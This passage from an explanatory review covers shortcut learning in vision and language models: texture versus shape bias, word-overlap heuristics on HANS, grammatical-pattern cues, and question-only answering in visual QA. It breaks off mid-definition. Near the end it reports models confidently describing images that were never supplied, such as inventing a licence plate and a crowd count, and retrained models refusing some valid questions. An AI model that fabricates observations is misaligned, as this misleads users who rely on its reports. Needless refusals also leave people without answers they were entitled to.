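If texture predicts the category well in the training pictures, a network can perform well without learning shape. To test this explanation, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surfaces no longer indicated what the object was. BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10% top-5 accuracy on the repainted set, compared with 70% on ordinary ImageNet, which confirms that small patches had become much less informative. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted set had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after standard training, and was more accurate under most kinds of image distortion. But its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, which counts only the first guess, was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after standard training. Training on both sets and then again on ordinary ImageNet raised accuracy to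 76.7%.

Hermann and colleagues achieved a similar shift with milder changes. In standard training, a network sees random crops covering as little as 8% of a picture, which often cut off an object's outline but keep much of its surface. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias reached 62.2% when the researchers instead limited random crops to at least 64% of the picture, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. This time the network did give more shape answers, which rose from 11.7% to 38.3% of the pictures, while texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3%.

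ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1% over the same series of changes. The training changes may have reduced accuracy in other ways, but texture is plausibly useful on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds that have similar shapes but can often be told apart by their coats. So the intended solution almost certainly uses texture to some extent, and a shape bias of 100% would not be a sensible target.

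Hermann and colleagues also asked whether convolutional networks find shape inherently harder to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers could also extract more shape information from the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks than the networks' answers reflected. They conclude that texture bias comes mainly from the training data.

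### The test pictures change it too

Style transfer covers the entire picture with texture, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance had produced much of the texture bias. They used a ResNet-50 with standard training and changed only the test pictures. The last three columns below are calculated from the shape bias and the share of pictures for which the network's answer matched either the shape or the texture.

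| Test pictures | Shape bias | Named shape | Named texture | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2018 pictures | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Whitening the background moved about 30% of the pictures from texture answers to shape answers, without changing how many the network failed to recognise. Shrinking the object had a further effect. Wolff and Wolff explain that halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but reduces its textured area to a quarter. In the last row, the score rises slightly even though the network recognised fewer shapes than in the row above, which again shows the weakness of the ratio.

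A white background isn't neutral either, because it makes the outline stand out. There is no obviously correct balance between shape and texture in an artificial picture, so neither 21% nor 88% is the network's true shape bias. The re-test shows that the same network can rely on either cue, depending on how much of each the picture contains.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) reached a similar result with a test modelled on studies of young children. They recorded whether a network's internal representation of one picture was closer to that of a second picture with the same shape or a third with the same texture. With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50's representation was closer to that of the same-shape picture only 2% of the time. As the researchers faded the background to white, the figure rose to slightly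 above 50%.

Tartaglini and colleagues also found that an untrained ResNet-50, with random internal settings, scored as strongly shape-biased. This is a reason for caution about this kind of test, because the matching shapes overlapped exactly and the test may have picked up shared pixels. When the researchers put the objects in random positions, all the models still matched by shape more often than chance, though the scores varied more.

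### Language and scale

Vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures, tend to have higher shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (March 2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested a range of these models on the 2018 pictures. When the models had to choose from the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, scored about 60%.

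Training on captions seems to affect shape bias more than the attached language model does. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with their own encoders, all of which had learned from captions. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoders and six had a lower one, with differences between −9.5 and +7.4 points. Most of the gap between these models and ResNet-50 was therefore already present in the encoders. Captions are not the only possible cause, since the encoders also differ from ResNet-50 in design and amount of training data. The paper cites earlier work in which transformers became more shape-biased with more training data, and image-generating models reached human levels of shape bias when used as classifiers.

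The wording of the prompt also affects a model's shape bias. Using different prompts, Gavrikov and colleagues moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias from 49% to 72%, with little effect on how often it named either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias similarly dropped from 96% to about 70% in a 2018 control experiment when researchers asked them to identify the texture and ignore the shape.

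### Removing one cue at a time

The present dispute began with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), which raises three objections to the 2018 experiment. The first is that the textures carry colour and pieces of contour as well as surface. The second is that the textures also fill the background. The third is that the human volunteers answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

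Their alternative is cue suppression. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- Coarse shuffling cuts the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and rearranges the squares, which breaks up the overall shape.
- Fine shuffling does the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts.
- A smoothing filter blurs surface detail but keeps strong edges.
- Conversion to greyscale removes colour.

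Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names. This table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and models kept:

| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
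| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Fine shuffling did by far the most damage to the standard ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and that researchers misread this as texture bias in the 2018 experiment. The better results of newer models suggest that the weakness is not inherent in convolution, since ConvNeXtV2 is a convolutional network and the two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training.

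Some of the difference between 80% and 28% arises because the alterations were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the fine detail, whereas fine shuffling destroyed more than 80% of the edge structure. Texture also matters more when there are more categories to tell apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with smoothed textures and 24% with fine shuffling. The 28% also depends on a strict scoring rule, which counted an answer only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. Counting the network's top answer instead raises the figure to 36%.

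The improvement from newer training is also hard to interpret. Several of the newer methods erase rectangles from training pictures or paste in rectangles from other pictures. As Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, networks trained this way may do better simply because their training included pictures with blocks in them.

Even so, the 2018 and 2025 results are compatible. A network that classifies by texture when the texture is clear, and by contours otherwise, would call the cat with elephant skin an elephant and still recognise most cats after smoothing. As described earlier, a network can use a cue without depending on it. The 2025 result is good evidence that ResNet-50 does not need much of the texture in everyday photographs, but weak evidence that it does not use texture.

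### Small patches, and the edges between them

BagNet did well on ImageNet using patches 33 pixels wide, but this does not show that the standard ResNet-50 relies only on such small patches. ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, on a test with only 16 categories, under fine shuffling, which cuts a 224-pixel picture into squares about 37 pixels wide and rearranges them. If it classified pictures the way BagNet does, shuffling should have done little harm, because the squares are slightly larger than BagNet's patches and all of them are still in the picture.

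Shuffling also creates artificial edges wherever two unrelated squares meet, and these might confuse a network that otherwise works well with small patches. To control for this, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the squares' edges from the shuffled picture onto the original, which adds the grid lines but leaves everything else in place. With 56-pixel squares, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 55% with full shuffling. With 28-pixel squares, it kept 54% and 7%, respectively.

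The lines alone produced about two fifths of the loss with 56-pixel squares and half of it with 28-pixel squares. There is no such control for 37-pixel squares, but a share between these two seems likely if the effects of lines and shuffling add up. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so this share may overstate the effect of the artificial edges themselves. These edges explain a good part of the standard ResNet-50's loss of accuracy, but probably not most of it. They explain very little of the loss in ConvNeXtV2. With 28-pixel squares, it kept 91% of its accuracy when only the lines were added and 35% with full shuffling.

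Patch size also complicates the comparison with BagNet. A 33-pixel patch fits inside a 37-pixel square in only 5 × 5 of the 37 × 37 possible positions, or about 2%. Nearly every patch that the 33-pixel BagNet processed in a shuffled picture would cross an artificial edge, so it might do badly too. Smaller patches make a fairer comparison because more of them would remain intact (about 32% of 17-pixel patches and 61% of 9-pixel patches), and BagNet still did fairly well on ImageNet with patches of those sizes. A network that relied on patches this small would probably have kept more than 28% of its accuracy, unless the damaged patches caused many errors. Running the BagNets on the same shuffled pictures would settle the question.

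The standard ResNet-50 probably needs contours that extend over more than 37 pixels. But it kept 83% of its accuracy when the squares were about 75 pixels wide, each a ninth of the picture, so it can recognise most of these objects without information about how the squares fit together. Evidence from a ninth of a picture is still local, even if it consists of contours. Burgert and colleagues may be right that this network does not depend mainly on texture, but it may still classify objects from fragments.

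High accuracy on coarsely shuffled images doesn't show that a model fails to perceive whole shapes, because people do perceive them and still kept 96.5% of their accuracy. It only means that a ninth of a picture is usually enough to identify one of 16 common objects.

### Fragments or whole shapes

Kayyam (2026) defends the texture claim and attributes networks' reliance on texture to convolution itself. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kayyam argues that cue suppression is unreliable because it never removes a cue completely. The experiment in the paper uses images 28 pixels wide in which every square is striped and every circle is dotted, so a network can learn to tell them apart by either shape or texture. The textures cover only the objects, which avoids the problem with the 2018 backgrounds.

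After training on 5,000 such pictures, networks classified new ones of the same kind almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks' answers followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that apparent evidence of shape bias typically reflects reliance on local fragments.

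This experiment shows that networks rely on texture when it is as predictive as shape and doesn't fill the background. It is much weaker evidence that convolution is the cause. Kayyam reports that texture alone consistently gave better results than shape alone, and the networks compared included a multilayer perceptron, a simple design with no built-in tendency to rely on small neighbourhoods. The choice of stimuli may matter more. Wolff and Wolff had trained a convolutional network on artificial shapes, colours and textures, and found that it relied on whichever feature covered more pixels. Its preferences reversed when they changed which features covered the large areas. In Kayyam's pictures, texture covers the object's whole surface, while shape is mostly limited to its outline.

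Kayyam agrees with Burgert and colleagues that older convolutional networks rely on the contours of an object's parts. They differ on whether this counts as seeing shape, which is a smaller disagreement than their papers' titles suggest.

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues tried to measure shape and texture more cleanly with a benchmark of 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. Ten of the categories are easiest to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement among human judges about what the new pictures showed was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the 2018 pictures, the scores were 0.73 and 0.29. People agreed so little about the 2018 textures that those pictures are a poor test of whether a network prefers texture.

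They replaced the old ratio with two separate scores:

shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct shape category)

texture sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct texture category)

A model scores 1/2 for a picture if the correct category is its second guess out of 1,000, and 1/100 if it is its hundredth. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of texture and shape sensitivity. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 pictures. This gives Burgert and colleagues only limited support, because the benchmark presents each cue separately. A preference of 0.49 means that the network recognizes the two kinds of picture about equally well, not that it would rely equally on both cues in a picture that contained them.

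Scoring shape and texture separately also changed the results for some training methods. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny alterations designed to fool the network, greatly increases shape bias on the 2018 pictures, but on the new benchmark it increased sensitivity to neither shape nor texture. Versions of OpenCLIP, which is trained on captions, and DINOv2, which is self-supervised, all clearly preferred shape on the new benchmark, although on the 2018 pictures only one of the three OpenCLIP models differed significantly from an even split.

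A model can score well on any of these measures without using the whole shape of an object. The visual anagrams described earlier do require whole shape, because each pair of pictures contains the same 16 patches in two arrangements. Across 86 models, Doshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between anagram scores and shape bias, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training, and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on anagram scores.

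This is the best evidence that a high shape bias can come from fragments. A network trained on repainted pictures has to stop relying on surface texture, but it can learn the contour of an ear or a wheel instead of the arrangement of a whole animal or bicycle. The anagram results are also evidence against the claim that vision models in general work this way, because the best of the 86 models, which included DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, came close to human performance. All of these are transformers, which is consistent with Kayyam's emphasis on architecture, but the transformer trained on labelled photographs did much worse, so transformers don't acquire this ability without suitable training.

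### Silhouettes and current models

The newest figures for commercial vision-language models date from April 2026 and mostly concern models released in 2025. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, tested 26 models on ordinary pictures and on white silhouettes of the same objects against black. Five of their six picture sets show everyday objects, animals or birds. The sixth consists of 1,160 Pokémon, the cartoon creatures, whose fans know a guessing game based on silhouettes. These are some of the results for that set:

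| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.4% | 3.1% |

Most models got much worse when texture was removed, but the collapse was not universal, although Baranwal and colleagues describe it that way. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not get much worse. The open-weight models' average fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on a set of ImageNet categories, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a set of thin objects such as combs and wires, which have little surface texture to remove.

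The paper also argues that the failure is architectural, because open-weight models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters all did badly on the Pokémon silhouettes. But those models could rarely name the creatures even in full colour, and a model that doesn't know a creature's name can't identify its silhouette, however well it perceives shape. Familiarity seems to matter for the commercial models too. GPT-4.1 identified 58% of the silhouettes from the first and best-known generation of Pokémon, and 39% of those from the eighth. Dedicated fans identify about 70% of the first generation.

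Some of the figures should be treated with caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 53.1% on silhouettes overall in one table but 33.6% on the first generation in another, although the paper says that models do best on that generation. The researchers also shrank every picture to at most 200 pixels and accepted only exact names, so a correct but less specific answer counted as wrong.

A larger problem is that a silhouette lacks much more than texture. It has no colour, no background and no contours inside the outline, such as eyes, joints or the edge of a folded wing. Some pairs, like the male and female Nidoran, are hard to tell apart by outline alone. The fall from 79% to 49% therefore shows that GPT-4.1 benefits from something in the full picture, but it doesn't show that texture is responsible. The smoothing filter that Burgert and colleagues used leaves the inner contours largely intact, and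 CLIP lost only 5% of its accuracy when the filter was applied in their much easier test.

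## Sentences on which word-matching rules fail

Text allows more precise tests than silhouettes do, because researchers can write cue-conflict sentences, on which a suspected rule always gives the wrong answer. With two possible answers, a model that follows the rule should score near zero on these items, while a model that guesses because the items are hard should score about 50%. A score far below chance is therefore much better evidence of a specific rule than a modest drop in accuracy.

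### Three nested rules

The best-known set of this kind is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built for *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It tests for three rules that a model might use to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
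- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. To keep the results separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure the items for a broader rule did not also fit a narrower one.

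HANS consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. For each rule, five templates produce pairs on which the rule is right, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which entails "The actor advised the lawyer". Another five produce pairs on which the rule is wrong, so half of the pairs are counterexamples.

Templates also let the researchers rule out some other explanations for failure. Almost any noun in the vocabulary can plausibly go with any verb, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, like a book reading a student. Some items depend on how a particular verb works (for example, "believed" can take a whole clause as its object). For these, the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

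They trained four models on MultiNLI. DA compares words without regard to their order, ESIM reads sentences word by word, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. BERT had also learned from a large amount of other text. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counted as "not entailed". This table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, rule right | Subsequence, rule right | Constituent, rule right | Overlap, rule wrong | Subsequence, rule wrong | Constituent, rule wrong |
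|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models were nearly perfect where the rules give the right answer, but nine of the twelve scores are below 10% where the rules give the wrong one. People also find these items harder than MultiNLI's, but they make different errors from the models. Paid online workers averaged 76%, not counting the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions, and were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on the others (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

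BERT did not always follow the rules. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored about 50% at recognising that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, but 0% at recognising that the other clause in the sentence need not be true either.

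BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, despite scoring zero on swaps. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. They think the models failed mainly because MultiNLI did little to train them to use the distinction in inference. If so, HANS shows that the models used word matching, but not that they were incapable of anything better.

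### Adding counterexamples to the training data

To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, an addition of about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on all three sets of counterexamples, so their architectures were not the obstacle. Their MultiNLI accuracy also rose very slightly. DA scored only 26% on the overlap counterexamples because its architecture ignores word order.

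A model could also score 100% by memorising the templates, so the researchers repeated the training without some of the 30 templates and tested the models on the omitted ones. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps it had not trained on. It scored 93% on pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", up from 1% before the extra training.

Passive sentences gave a very different result. When the passive pairs added to the training data were all non-entailed, BERT's accuracy on entailed passive pairs fell from 100% to 0%. When the added pairs were all entailed, it scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. BERT had apparently learned to give every pair with a passive premise the same label, which is another shallow heuristic.

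The extra training helped somewhat on another team's test, which used comparisons such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On non-entailed pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A model can thus learn something from counterexamples that is more general than their templates, but a perfect score on HANS after such training is weak evidence that it has.

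Writing counterexamples also requires someone to suspect the rule first. *UNMASK* automates this step by having a language model propose patterns as short programs that run on the training data. Without any information about HANS, the method found three versions of the overlap cue and the negation cue. Adjusting BERT's training with the confirmed patterns raised its overall HANS score from 52% to 65%, but RoBERTa scored 74% without any adjustment.

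### Why both halves matter

Overall scores like these can hide a strong lean towards one answer. A model that answers "entailment" on a share p of the items, whatever they contain, scores p on the half where that answer is right and 1 − p on the other half, so its average is always 50%. The average therefore measures how well a model tells the two kinds of pair apart, while the gap between the two halves measures how strongly it leans towards one answer. In a replication reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), BERT averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items.

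A high score on the counterexamples alone can be equally misleading. *Shortcut Suite*, a collection of tests that Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, includes 3,000 HANS items for each rule. The researchers gave these to chat models that they had not trained for the task, first asking for a direct answer and then for step-by-step reasoning. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy where the rule is right and the second is accuracy where it is wrong:

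| Model and prompt | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 94.0 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 61.3 | 96.0 / 94.0 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, direct | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, step by step | 59.7 / 74.6 | 52.5 / 56.8 | 53.9 / 41.7 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
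| Mistral-7B, step by step | 76.5 / 94.7 | 83.7 / 63.5 | 71.2 / 58.4 |

When answering directly, Mistral-7B scored 96% on the overlap counterexamples, almost as high as GPT-4's score. But it also rejected nearly half of the pairs that are entailments, so its tendency to answer "no" accounts for much of the 96%.

Step-by-step prompting mostly removed LLaMA2-Chat-13B's bias towards answering "entailment" without making it better at judging which pairs are entailments. Yuan and colleagues cite the model's gain of 40.9 points on the constituent counterexamples when they conclude that such prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. But the model's accuracy on the other half of that set fell by 42 points, so its average went from 48.4% to 47.8%. Its averages on the overlap and subsequence sets changed by only a few points.

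Mistral-7B's average on the overlap set rose from 75% to 86%. GPT-4's average rose from 88% to 95% on the constituent set but fell from 85% to 80% on the subsequence set.

Putting examples in the prompt could increase the model's reliance on word overlap. With three MultiNLI examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84% to 39% on the half of the test where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, and rose from 70% to 93% on the other half. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model picked up biases from the examples.

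They also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts when they answer directly. The evidence is mixed. On the subsequence counterexamples, LLaMA3-70B scored 40% and LLaMA3-8B scored 48%, but the larger model's average over both halves was slightly higher (70% against 68%). On the constituent set, the larger model did worse both on the counterexamples and on average.

Word matching can also affect a model's reasoning steps. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic problems with an irrelevant fact added. Some of these facts shared a name with the question, such as a fact about Judy's mother when the question was how many apples Judy has. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 used such a fact 36% of the time, compared with 21% for an irrelevant fact without a matching name. In longer artificial problems, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2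 were more likely to choose the wrong fact when many steps remained than when they were close to the answer.

*Shortcut Suite* also tests negation words, by adding an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. This lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MultiNLI items from 85.6% to 54.3%. Adding repeated phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", lowered it to 67.4%, so much of the drop probably comes from adding an odd phrase, whether or not it contains a negation. One of the negated phrases, "and history never change", isn't a tautology, and a careful reader might well change their answer because of it.

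### Newer models

The chat models in the table date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, released in 2024, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI without examples in the prompt. Adding a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised the HANS score to 87% but lowered the MultiNLI score to 75%. The descriptions exaggerated small differences between sentences and led GPT-4o to answer "not entailed" more often. That is the correct answer on HANS counterexamples, so giving it more often raises the score whether or not the model understands the sentences better.

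In a related test, models judge whether a conclusion follows logically, even if it is hard to believe. A model might take a shortcut and accept whatever sounds true. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six models scored above 95%, while five scored below 70%. The best group included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, and their answers matched believability only about half the time. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 52%. On this test at least, the stronger models of 2025 had largely stopped relying on believability. The test doesn't measure word matching, so a model could pass it and still fail on HANS.

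Good scores on the older benchmarks don't show whether a model relies on shallow cues, because those benchmarks still reward them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that when every noun was deleted from MultiNLI items, systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with 14% to 29% on a dataset whose writers had tried to fool models.

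### Grammatical patterns as cues

HANS and the negation tests concern cues visible in the words. A sentence's grammatical pattern could also be a cue, and a list of suspicious words would not reveal it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate such patterns with subject areas. They define a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

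They illustrate the idea with the question "Where is Paris located?" and four variants of it:

| Variant | Prompt | Same pattern? | Meaning kept? | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No | None |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No | None |
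| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes | France |

A model that relies on the pattern might answer "France" to the antonym and disfluent prompts. It should also do badly when a pattern it associates with one subject appears in a question about another. Shaib and colleagues therefore tested each variant in-domain, with the pattern's usual subject, and cross-domain, with a different one.

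To control what the models had learned, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 sentences stating facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. A sentence about a place's country, for example, had the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The researchers kept the wording vague so that it would not indicate the subject. These are the results for the largest version, with 13 billion parameters:

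| Variant | Accuracy in-domain | Accuracy cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The smaller versions also lost 0.41 to 0.51 on exact prompts, so using a larger model did not prevent the loss. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to associate a sentence form with a type of answer, and that this association can affect its answers to new combinations.

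In one example, the model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was Spain, but the model wrote "province", and it is unclear whether this was an error. During training, that form of sentence had always introduced a thing's category, and the vague wording gave no other indication of what to supply, so "province" is a reasonable answer under the convention the researchers had taught the model.

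The disfluent results also suggest that the grammatical pattern alone does not drive the answers. Those prompts keep the sequence of parts of speech, yet the model got only 13% of them right in-domain. The antonym prompts also keep some of the original words. The antonym version of the country sentence, "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with". Its two reversals also roughly cancel out, since lacking a detachment is much like having an association. The high antonym scores could therefore reflect shared words and partly preserved meaning, rather than a pattern that overrides meaning.

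### Released models and garbled questions

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as released, using prompt templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks. On a test that asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, accuracy on the synonym prompts fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both settings. On an inference task, GPT-4o's in-domain accuracy was 0.89 on both kinds of meaningless prompt but only 0.44 on the synonyms. This result would be unexpected from a model that understands the instructions or from one that follows their grammar.

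OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, and it does not fit the expected profile well. By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on grammatical patterns should do well in-domain on antonym and disfluent prompts, but in the tweet test OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 on the antonym prompts and 0.15 on the disfluent ones. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm what those models trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

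The method also creates some of the difference it is meant to detect. For a released model, the researchers counted a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and cross-domain if it did not. A prompt that differs from a failed prompt by only a few synonyms is likely to fail too, whatever the model relies on. The number of items may also have been very small, since all four of Llama-4's in-domain scores on the tweet test are multiples of one sixth, allowing for rounding.

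Another explanation for correct answers to meaningless prompts is that the model is repairing a garbled question. People often make typing errors, and someone who writes "Where is Paris undefined?" most likely wants to know where Paris is, so "France" would be a sensible answer.

Some of GPT-4o-mini's answers fit this explanation. Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, it replied that the attitude was positive. It may have treated "not" as a mistake, because people rarely ask a classifier for a wrong label. But it may equally have ignored the word because the rest of the prompt was familiar, which would produce the same answer.

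Repairing garbled questions does not explain the results for the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models. They did badly on disfluent prompts, where repair would have helped most, and their accuracy also fell on cross-domain prompts that were grammatical. Repair is a much more plausible explanation for the released models' results. Shuffling the words of a garbled question could help separate the two explanations, because it destroys the grammatical pattern but keeps the clues to what the user wanted. A model should still often answer "France" if it repairs questions, but not if it relies on the pattern. Giving the models an explicit option to say that a question makes no sense would also help, because a user who asks a meaningless question may prefer a good guess to a refusal.

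## Questions answered with the image or text removed

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a written question about it, and it can often guess the answer from the wording of the question. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Visual7W, an early multiple-choice test, models given only the question and the possible answers were competitive with models that also received the picture. A later dataset, VQA v2, pairs each question with pictures that call for different answers, but some cues remained. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) reports that an automatic search of VQA v2's training set found about 1.12 million predictive rules, about 90% of which combined words in the question with something in the picture.

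### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) reports how recent vision-language models respond to questions about an image when there is no image. The researchers wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described a non-existent image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such a description a mirage. For example, Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd.

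The rate depends on the model and the prompt. Most of the models reached 90% to 100% when the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57% to 75% across 14 models. The CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a smaller experiment with 12 simulated patients, in which models invented a diagnosis only 18% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that retraining cut the rate for blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the retrained models also refused some questions that had the right image.

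An answer based on a mirage can still be correct. To find out how often it is, Asadi and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images:

- MMMU-Pro has academic questions in 30 subjects.
- Video-MMMU has academic questions about videos.
- Video-MME has questions about videos of many kinds, including sport and film.
- VQA-RAD has yes/no questions about radiology images.
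- MicroVQA has questions about microscope images.
- MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions.

They defined the mirage score as

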